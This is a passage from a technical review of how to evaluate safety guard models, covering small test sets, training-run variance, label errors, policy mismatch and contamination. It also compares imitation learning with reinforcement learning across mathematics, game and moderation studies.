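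Standard confidence intervals are too narrow on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals for F1 also fell short. At a perfect score, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width. For accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval. If a model gets 100 out of 100 items correct, that interval is 96.3% to 100%. For F1, they recommend a Bayesian interval. This method adds one to each of the four counts (unsafe items caught and missed, safe items passed and flagged), draws random sets of underlying rates that fit those counts, and computes F1 for each set.

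### Where the variation comes from

A significant paired test shows that one trained model is better than another on items like those in the benchmark. It doesn't establish that RL is a better method than imitation, because another run of the same training recipe would have produced a different model.

*Safety Through Reasoning*, the Nvidia study that trained many variants of one guard model, is unusual in measuring several kinds of variation on the same task. The F1 figures below are averages over its safety benchmarks unless the table names another test.

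| Source of variation | What changes | Size in *Safety Through Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at inference | The same model generates new outputs | Standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.004; up to 0.022 on the small custom-policy test CoSA |
| Training subset | A new random draw of training examples | Standard deviation of 0.016 with 500 examples, 0.005 with 5,000 |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the number of passes over the data | With 500 examples, mean F1 of 0.746 after 5 passes and 0.828 after 50 |
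| Training seed | The random order of examples and other random choices in training | Not measured separately |
| Test items | A new sample of items | Not measured |

The standard deviation over repeated generations is the easiest of these to obtain, and it is often the only one in a paper. It covers only the first row, because the model, its training data and the test items stay the same from one generation to the next. A label-first guard read at a fixed threshold would give identical results every time, so its standard deviation would be zero even on a test set of 20 items.

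Variation from inference sampling can still be large on other tasks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on mathematics tests. On the smallest tests, with 30 and 40 problems, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved a model's score by up to 8 points. The developers of OpenRS, a family of small RL-trained models, had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Averaged over ten seeds, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9% to 31.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from.

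Developers can easily reduce this kind of noise by averaging several outputs per item. In Wang's example comparing two versions of a coding agent, averaging each item's results over five successive checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) raised z from 1.7 to 3.5. A label-first guard needs no averaging because its probability of "unsafe" is available directly. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and may only turn sampling noise into larger differences between items.

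Variation between training runs takes more compute to measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and the scores varied more across those runs than under any change of data or recipe in the study. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, but they show that a single run per recipe could not have ranked the recipes. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance variation in the items would explain, but on another, fewer did.

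When sources of variation are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add. Suppose the paired standard error from the test items is 0.7 points, as in the 110–90 split, and scores from repeated training have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run per method, training variation adds a standard error of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points, to the difference between methods. The combined standard error is then about 1.0 point, so chance alone often produces a one-point gain. Five runs per method would lower the combined standard error to about 0.8 points. Lowering it below 0.7 would take more test items, regardless of the number of runs.

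### Averages, repeated tests and selection

Guard papers commonly report an average over six to ten benchmarks, which can strengthen the evidence. If four independent benchmarks each show a gain with z = 1.2, none is convincing alone, but together they give z = 4.8/√4 = 2.4. Wang recommends combining z-values this way and checking whether they agree in direction.

A plain average of scores is less reliable, because it gives a small, noisy benchmark as much influence as a large one. If the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points on one benchmark and 4 points on another, the standard error of the average is 2 points, which is worse than using the first benchmark alone. Adding benchmarks also does not reduce the variation between training runs, because all the scores come from the same trained model and a lucky seed can raise every one of them.

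Average accuracy can also hide which kind of error a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven safety benchmarks into a single balanced format and found that one model flagged 85% of the benign content, while another missed 54% of the harmful content.

The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by chance. With ten independent benchmarks and no real difference on any, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compared classifiers of patients' descriptions of their symptoms, provides an example. On 546 items, the disagreements between two language models favored one over the other 17 to 6, for a p-value of 0.035. This was the second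 smallest of four p-values, so Holm's correction multiplied it by three, raising it to 0.104. An uncorrected bootstrap interval for the difference between the same two models excluded zero.

Selecting a checkpoint has a similar effect but isn't visible in the results table. RL runs often save many checkpoints. If ten of them are equally good and any two disagree on 5% of 2,000 items, the one with the best test score will on average appear about 0.5 points better than it is. The same applies to the best run of a hyperparameter sweep. If the developer tunes RL over 20 runs but takes the imitation baseline from a single run, only RL's score is inflated. Choosing on a separate validation set removes this bias. The bias can't explain a negative result, such as the 1.1-point drop for the best GRPO run in *Safety Through Reasoning*.

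### Wrong and disputed labels

All these calculations assume that the test labels are correct. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images, shows that flipping a random fraction ε of labels multiplies a measured difference by 1 − 2ε. The same is true when comparing two guard models, because where they disagree, a wrong label counts the wrong model as correct without changing the number of disagreements. If 10% of labels are wrong, a true gain of 1 point shows up as 0.8, and detecting it takes about 12,300 items instead of 7,800.

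The label error rate that matters is the one on items where the two models disagree, and those items are probably the hardest to label. If 30% of their labels are wrong, a model that is right on 70% of them will appear to be right on only 58%.

Systematic errors in the test labels can also enlarge a difference. Suppose GPT-4 labelled the test set and wrote the reasoning traces for the imitation stage. A student that learned GPT-4's mistakes is then marked correct when it repeats them, and an RL stage that corrects those mistakes lowers the score.

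One way to find wrong labels is to check the items on which a capable system disagrees with them. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a moderation system in which language models argue over a written policy. Its developers examined such disagreements and found several flagged responses that, in their judgement, human annotators had wrongly labelled safe. This procedure misses any error that the system shares with the dataset, and every correction it produces favours CourtGuard. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) acknowledges the first limitation in its own audit of general machine-learning data, where reviewers also checked only flagged items.

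Some of these corrections may reflect a different policy rather than annotator error. For example, the JailJudge dataset labels as safe a response that recommends cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes. CourtGuard applied a policy from the industry group MLCommons that forbids presenting misleading information as fact, which makes the response unsafe.

The figures from other checks vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things:

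- *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, took its labels from five language models and kept only items on which at least four agreed. Human annotators still agreed with those labels only 81.6% of the time.
- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuard's data that a strong guard model had misclassified. Agreement beyond chance was 0.55. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones, with the same prompts, teacher and student, raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.
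- *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports much cleaner data. Two reviewers agreed with 128 and 127 of 128 sampled labels, though they were checking labels and explanations that already existed, which is easier than labelling from scratch.
- *ATBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' safety, had five reviewers check every item before release. They changed few safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk.

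Better annotation would fix only some of these problems. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined items in BeaverTails and WildGuard on which annotators disagreed and found three causes. Some annotators misapplied the instructions, for example by judging the prompt instead of the response. The policy left some cases unclear, such as a response that declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer. In other cases, annotators had different values, for instance about sexual information. *GLiGuard* (2026) manually reviewed a guard model's errors and traced a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Some of the false alarms were on fragments such as "Like a gun?", which nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

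A language model could label the thousands of extra items needed to reach 7,800. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to correct for the errors in such labels using a small human-labelled set. In its simulations, the large machine-labelled set beat the small human-labelled one only when the model caught most failures and raised few false alarms. That accuracy is hard to achieve on borderline safety items, where people themselves disagree.

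### Different policies and leaked test items

A guard trained under one policy is often tested on data labelled under another. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets, but mapping their categories onto a common list introduced so much mismatch that its developers relabelled all the data. In CourtGuard, with the model and procedure unchanged, adding OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons policy raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%.

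Part of a gain on such a test may therefore come from a shift in strictness. If the imitation-trained model flags too much by the test set's standard, an RL stage that makes it more lenient will raise F1 even if the model is no better at telling safe from unsafe. Changing the imitation-trained model's threshold might have had the same effect. Comparing the two models' recall at the same false positive rate separates a change in strictness from a better ability to distinguish safe from unsafe content.

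Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. If they were in the shared base model's data, both models in a matched comparison benefit, though not necessarily equally. If they were only in the RL data, only the RL model benefits, and its score no longer measures what it learned about the policy.

One way to check a gain is to test the models on newer problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that two RL-trained models improved on the 2024 AIME problems but not significantly on the 2025 ones. They attribute this to overfitting on a familiar test, which is plausible, but each year has only 30 problems, so a real gain could also fail to reach significance.

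Correcting a test set's labels offers another way to check whether a model has memorised them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Reviewers for the study corrected 211 of 363 suspicious labels in a public test set. A model that had memorised the old labels should have lost accuracy on the corrected items. Instead, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right, and 5 changed from right to wrong. Guard developers could run the same check on any public test set for safety whose labels have been corrected in an audit.

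### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. **Count the items.** Find the number of safe and unsafe items as well as the total. At 10% disagreement, 2,000 items can reliably detect about two points of accuracy, and F1 needs more if unsafe items are rare.
2. **Look for a paired result.** The best evidence is the number of disagreements each model wins, or a paired bootstrap interval. If the paper gives only totals, use √(p(1 − p)/n) as a rough standard error and look for a difference of at least twice that.
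3. **Read what the ± covers.** A spread over repeated generations says nothing about new items or new training runs.
4. **Count the training runs.** One run per method compares two models. Several runs are needed to compare two methods.
5. **Check the selection.** Both methods should have similar tuning budgets, and the developer should have chosen checkpoints on data outside the test set.
6. **Match the operating point.** Compare recall at the same false positive rate, or at least look at precision and recall separately.
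7. **Find out who wrote the labels, and under which policy.** Be wary if the same model labelled the test set and taught one of the competitors.
8. **Look for the gain elsewhere.** A similar gain on a newer or private test set is stronger evidence than a larger one on a single public benchmark.

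## What comparisons of imitation and reinforcement learning found on other tasks

The expectation that RL generalises better than imitation comes mainly from studies of mathematics, puzzles and navigation, where a program can check the answer. Researchers have since challenged that expectation, mostly by questioning whether imitation had comparable training data.

### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

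Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values stated in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", then was told in the test prompt to give relative ones such as "left".

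Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through some imitation, and used equal computation. These are the scores under the changed rules, as success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
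| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the gap comes from imitation making the model worse. RL's own gains are modest, especially in the card game.

In the RL runs, a program also checked each answer and added its feedback to the prompt, and the model could then try again. With up to ten checks per game, RL improved performance on the text card game under the new rules by 5.99 points. With only one check and the same amount of computation, the improvement was 0.48 points. The smaller gain is more relevant to guard models, because they give one verdict and get no feedback on it.

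RL also depended on the earlier imitation training. Without it, every RL run on the text card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not extract an answer from. But RL failed to restore performance on the new rules when it started from a checkpoint that had been through far too much imitation training.

### Narrow prompts, weak data and short training

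Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that imitation had taught the models to ignore the rules in the prompt, because those rules never changed during training. To test this, they built a version of Sokoban in which the prompt asked for numbers instead of direction words, but the scoring program still accepted only direction words. The imitation-trained models scored about as well as on the original task, because they could still solve the puzzle and kept answering with direction words.

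Imitation did much better on unseen rules when the researchers varied the prompts. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt, and the card game used several values for the face cards. For harder puzzles, such as larger grids, the researchers also added reasoning traces, and the combination matched or beat RL. However, those traces came from a model they had first trained with RL on each task, so the imitating model was learning behaviour that RL had found.

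A guard model trained on one fixed policy can have the same problem, because it can learn the labels without using the policy text. Llama Guard's training varied the prompt by deleting categories from some examples. A fair test of whether RL helps a guard follow new policies should train the imitation baseline on similarly varied prompts.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that imitation can also look worse than it is if training stops too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning traces. One pass through the data improved mathematics scores but had mixed effects on other tasks, and several scores fell before they rose. After eight passes, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 63.3%, up from 44.1% for the base model. With lower-quality solutions, the science score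 fell to 38.4%. Longer training also helped in Nvidia's guard model study.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to data and proposes filtering the imitation data to close the gap. Better data may not remove every difference. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar elements and found that RL avoids copying combinations that were frequent in training. A guard model could make this mistake if, for example, most training items that mentioned a drug were violations.

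### Forgetting and distance from the base model

A model can also lose old abilities while it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for imitation and RL. The RL reward was 0 or 1, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while imitation lowered them substantially.

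The best predictor of forgetting was how much the trained model's probability distribution differed from the base model's on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment shows why the methods differ. The model had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Imitation pushed the model towards an arbitrary choice among the correct digits, whereas RL mostly reinforced those the model was already more likely to choose. When the researchers instead used imitation with the correct labelling closest to the base model, the model forgot even less than it did with RL. Imitating the outputs of an RL-trained model gave about the same result as RL.

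Further experiments tested whether RL's advantage came from using fresh samples from the current model or from penalising wrong answers. Reinforcing only the correct fresh samples worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that penalised wrong answers but used a fixed dataset behaved like ordinary imitation. The advantage therefore came from the fresh samples.

The accompanying theorem says that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the fully correct output distribution closest to the starting model. This gives RL an advantage only if more than one output distribution is fully correct. A label-first guard has one correct output per item, so every perfectly trained model has the same output distribution on the training items, and the theorem predicts no difference between the methods. A reason-first guard can reach the correct verdict through many traces, so the argument applies to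 it.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) compared imitation and RL on questions about what characters in a story believe. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on one test after imitation and 84.5% after RL. But imitation reduced its score on school mathematics almost to zero, and RL did not. A guard model doesn't need arithmetic, but it must still be able to read and apply an unfamiliar policy after training.

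### How RL can win without adding information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training on human preferences, given as pairs of outputs with the better one marked. An offline method trains the model directly on these pairs. An online method uses the same pairs to train a reward model, which then scores fresh outputs from the model being trained. Training a reward model can lose information from the pairs but cannot add any, and the researchers prove that both methods reach the same solution under idealised conditions.

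In practice, the online method's win rate on a summarisation task was about 10 to 12 points higher than the offline method's, as judged by GPT-4o. Both methods used the same Pythia models, starting checkpoint, preference data and optimiser (DPO). Neither extra training steps nor extra prompts accounted for the gap.

The explanation that best fitted the experiments is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple judgement from limited data, and RL then only has to search among models that do well by that judgement. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

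- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, the online method gained about one point at most.
- **A reward for word overlap with a reference summary.** Here a judge needs to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The online method gained nothing.

A label-first verdict is an even more extreme case than a two-word summary. Judging whether "unsafe" is the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so this mechanism offers RL no advantage. The effect is less clear when a guard writes a reasoning trace. RL then has more text to search over, but the usual reward compares the verdict with a stored label, much as the overlap reward used a stored summary. This reward does not provide a simple general rule for telling good reasoning from bad.

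### New ability or better selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models.

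The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested, so distillation had added to what the base model could do.

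Several later papers reach similar conclusions. In the theoretical model in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), RL only reweights the base model's existing strategies, so a strategy with zero probability stays at zero. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's output distribution rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its test on Qwen3-14B decisive, but the evidence is weak. Pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which is consistent with solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20.

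Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference drawn from falling pass@256, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%. Further training on the problem cannot raise that figure, but it can still narrow the range of answers, including on other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes over the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

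They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems that it had solved became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that ordinary RL does not always narrow the range of solvable problems. It is weaker evidence of entirely new ability, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

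The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. The proposed explanation is that imitation had already shown the model the solutions, so there was less left to learn through RL. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary RL without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains.

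### Matched comparisons from 2026

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran one of the controls that guard model studies usually lack, training Qwen3-4B-Base with both GRPO and rejection sampling on the same prompts, with the same answer checker and length limit and three seeds per method. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and then calculate a number, such as a count or a median. For rejection sampling, the base model answered each prompt 192 times, and training used only the correct answers. Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling over 27 runs but used an existing recipe for GRPO without tuning it.

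The base model scored 67.3% on 300 test problems. The trained models scored as follows:

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Only those the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of these, models trained with rejection sampling solved 23.3% to 29.7%, and models trained with GRPO solved 40.7% to 58.0%. One likely reason is that about a third of the mixed prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for rejection sampling. Giving hard prompts more weight in rejection sampling might close part of the gap.

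Fresh sampling explains another part of the gap. Chaudhry recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points by repeating rejection sampling in three rounds, each time drawing answers from the latest model. GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Chaudhry also found no sign that GRPO made more problems solvable. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

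Rewarding format alone can raise accuracy. In a control run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating a final answer, whether or not it was correct. Average accuracy over sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, although accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token fell slightly. Guard models are often trained with a format reward too, so a higher score after RL may partly reflect fewer unreadable verdicts.

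Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found a more favourable result for imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse than RL when trained on one correct solution per prompt, but RL had used eight rollouts per prompt. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had used, imitation came close to RL. With about 138,000 solutions, including 98,000 with wrong final answers, it matched RL. Imitation beat RL when trained on the best mixture, which took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

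This result doesn't make RL unnecessary, because most of the best data came from a model already trained with RL. The different data source also helps explain why the result differs from Chaudhry's, where rejection sampling used answers from the untrained base model.

Format may have affected these scores too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per prompt 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the imitation model probably gave many answers that the scoring program could not read.

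As of late 2026, the evidence no longer supports the general claim that imitation memorises and RL generalises. Imitation can match RL when it has varied prompts, enough training and good demonstrations. But in the experiments by Shenfeld, Lin and Hou, the demonstrations that let imitation match RL came partly or wholly from RL-trained models. RL is therefore still useful for finding good demonstrations, which a developer could then use to train other models by imitation. Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities, though most of the measured gains are in reliability.

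### Whether a good imitation score predicts a good result after RL

Developers often start RL from the imitation checkpoint with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL, averaged over seven mathematics tests.

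Some choices improved the score after imitation but not the score after RL. Training for eight passes over the same imitation data instead of two gave a better model before RL but a worse one after it. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly during imitation but left less room for improvement in RL. With Qwen3-4B-base, imitation raised the score substantially but did not improve the final result after RL.

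The model's loss on held-out reasoning examples and its pass@k at a large k both predicted the final score better. A guard developer can use the loss directly. Pass@k at a large k is useless for verdicts, because almost any model will give both possible answers given enough attempts. The share of items on which a model's sampled verdicts disagree may be a better substitute, since GRPO can learn from those items, but it needs testing on guard models.

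### What carries over to safety verdicts

The first obstacle is that a model can guess the correct answer without sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces contain sound reasoning, which leads to the correct answer 95% of the time. In mathematics, unsound reasoning might reach the correct answer 2% of the time, so about 98% of the rewarded traces would be sound. With only two possible verdicts, unsound reasoning might be right 50% of the time, and only 66% of the rewarded traces would be sound. Rejection sampling has the same weakness because it keeps the traces that reinforcement learning would reward.

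Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 difficult school mathematics problems that the base model had answered correctly. People can read moderation traces too, but they may disagree about whether an argument applies the policy correctly, and no program can decide who is right. Moderation labels are also less certain than answers in mathematics. Where annotators disagree, RL rewards the model for matching the recorded label, even if another reading of the policy is equally reasonable.

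RL's effect on reliability should still carry over, and narrowing a guard's range of answers does little harm because the operator normally needs only one verdict. But greater reliability can be mistaken for a better understanding of the policy. For example, a model that gives the correct verdict in 80% of samples on nine-tenths of the items, and in 20% of samples on the rest, has an average accuracy of 74%. If training only made the model always give its most common verdict for each item, accuracy would rise to 90%, but the model would still be wrong about the same tenth of the items. A majority vote over many samples from the original model would achieve the same accuracy without RL. Comparing an RL-trained guard with such a vote would therefore show whether RL had done more than make the model consistent.

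The benefits of fresh samples, including less forgetting, should also apply to guards that reason before giving a verdict, because many reasoning traces can lead to the same verdict. For guards that give the label first, the theory and the two-word summary experiment give little reason to expect an advantage from RL. The lesson about varied prompts applies to both types.

Evidence from other tasks with few possible answers is limited. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites the Med-RLVR study, in which RL beat imitation by 8 points on medical multiple-choice questions from outside the training distribution. So RL can help even when the answer is short. But a guard model may well gain less, because medical exam questions usually have an agreed answer, and with more than two options a guess is less likely to be rewarded.

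## Guard models trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning

Several teams have measured a guard model before and after adding RL. Their results range from a gain of 15 points in R@P90 to a loss of about one point in F1. If thorough imitation leaves RL little to learn from, the gains should be largest where the imitation stage was least thorough.

### A cold start of 1,383 traces

Li and colleagues gave GSPR the lightest imitation stage, a cold start on 1,383 distilled traces. The RL stage used about 49,000 labelled items, with five rollouts each. They ran the experiment on two base models. The in-domain tests are the test portions of four training datasets, and the out-of-domain tests are four datasets with unfamiliar policies. The table gives the average accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe verdict, in percent.

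| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, in domain | Qwen2.5-7B, out of domain | Qwen3-8B, in domain | Qwen3-8B, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 92.7 |
| Imitation only (cold start) | 81.9 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| RL only, reward for verdict and category | 82.3 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| RL only, reward for verdict | 85.5 | 92.8 | 84.4 | 93.0 |
| Imitation, then RL | 85.7 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 93.1 |

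The in-domain tests contain 8,136 items. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two average accuracies on these tests has a standard error of about 0.4 points. RL after the cold start raised average accuracy by 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 with Qwen3-8B, about nine standard errors each, and accuracy rose on all four datasets for both models. These gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test items.

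Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each cell in the table comes from one run. Another experiment gives some idea of its size. The team trained six versions of the two-stage Qwen2.5 model on a smaller training set, changing only how much the reward depended on the verdict and on the category. The six in-domain averages ranged from 86.3% to 87.1%. If variation between runs moves the score no more than that, the in-domain gain is real.

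RL without a cold start was much less stable. With Qwen2.5-7B, the version rewarded only for its verdict nearly matched the two-stage model, while the version rewarded for verdict and category did three points worse. The second run seems to have gone wrong on WildGuardTest, where it named the right category for only 17.5% of items despite being rewarded for doing so, compared with 66.9% for the verdict-only run. Li and colleagues conclude that the cold start is necessary, but the verdict-only result suggests that it isn't for verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B. The cold start may mainly have made a more complicated reward trainable. On Qwen3-8B, the two-stage model was about two points ahead of both RL-only versions in domain.

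The imitation cold start also lowered Qwen3-8B's in-domain accuracy from 83.9% to 82.7%. The two stages together gained 2.5 points over the untrained model, so about a third of the apparent gain from RL was recovery of accuracy lost during imitation.

The out-of-domain gains are weaker evidence. Half of the 2.7-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B comes from one dataset, Do-Not-Answer, in which 854 of the 939 responses are safe. Accuracy there rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but a classifier that called everything safe would score 90.9%. F1 there rose only from 37.6% to 38.8%. HEx-PHI, another of the four datasets, has no safe prompts, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would get a perfect score. With Qwen3-8B, both stages together added 0.4 points, about one standard error, to the untrained model's 92.7%, and accuracy on OpenAI Moderation fell by 1.9 points.

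RL more clearly improved the model's ability to name the violated category. With Qwen2.5-7B, in-domain category accuracy rose from 68.4% after the cold start to 78.3% after RL, and out-of-domain accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.7%. A category is harder to guess than one of two verdicts, so a correct category is better evidence that the model applied the policy.

In these comparisons, the RL model still trained on about 48,000 labelled items that the imitation model never saw. Li and colleagues did, however, train one Qwen2.5 model by imitation on the full training set, and it scored 91.8% on verdicts and 62.2% on categories out of domain. They compare this with 92.8% and 79.7% for GRPO, which they describe as a comparison without a cold start. Those GRPO figures, however, are identical to the two-stage model's. The matching GRPO run without a cold start scored 91.0% and 56.1%, lower than imitation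 on both.

Other RL runs did better than imitation. The verdict-only run reached 92.8% and 74.1%, and a run with PPO, the older RL method, reached 93.5% and 76.4%. Nearly all of PPO's lead on verdicts comes from OpenAI Moderation. Most of the 49,000 items have labels but no teacher traces, so the full imitation model presumably learned to output labels without reasoning. If so, the comparison measures the combined effect of reasoning and RL.

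Two student annotators also examined 80 wrong verdicts from the two-stage model. In 20 cases the model had misread the policy, in 17 it had flagged permitted content, and in 10 its verdict contradicted its reasoning.

### A few hundred expert labels at Meta

One reason Liu and colleagues at Meta tried RL was that expert labels are slow to collect. New expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week, so a few thousand good labels can take several months. The team tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on three private moderation tasks. The RL stage used 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

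RL alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat imitation on tens of thousands. Adding RL after imitation on thousands of examples raised R@P90 by 5 to 15 points. After imitation on tens of thousands, the gain from RL shrank and eventually levelled off. This trend is the best evidence in these studies that more imitation leaves less for RL to add, because the task, base model and RL data stayed the same while the amount of imitation changed.

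The claim about data efficiency is less secure. The team drew the RL examples the same way as the expert-labelled set that defines the correct answers. If the larger imitation set had noisier labels, or its reviewers read the policy slightly differently, some of RL's advantage came from better labels. Training by imitation on the same 661 examples would test this directly. Imitation can also be data-efficient when the targets include reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a model that imitated 5,000 reasoning traces had an average F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.841 for one that imitated the whole training set.

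It is also unclear how precise the R@P90 gains are. In a Task 1 experiment, a recall of 0.58 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.68, which implies that the test set had only about 85 violating items. On a test set of that size, a 5-point gain in recall would be about one standard error and a 15-point gain nearly three, before counting the uncertainty in the threshold. The overall gain is more credible than any one of these figures because it was repeated across three tasks.

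#### More than a majority vote

The Meta team's results on Task 2 show how much of RL's gain could have come from a majority vote. The team counted an item as correct if at least half of its sampled outputs were correct.

| Samples per item | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Voting over 32 samples gave the imitation model half of the ten-point gain without RL. But the RL model did better with one sample than the imitation model did with 32, so the RL stage must have changed the majority verdict on some items. The expert labels used in that stage could explain those changes just as well as RL itself.

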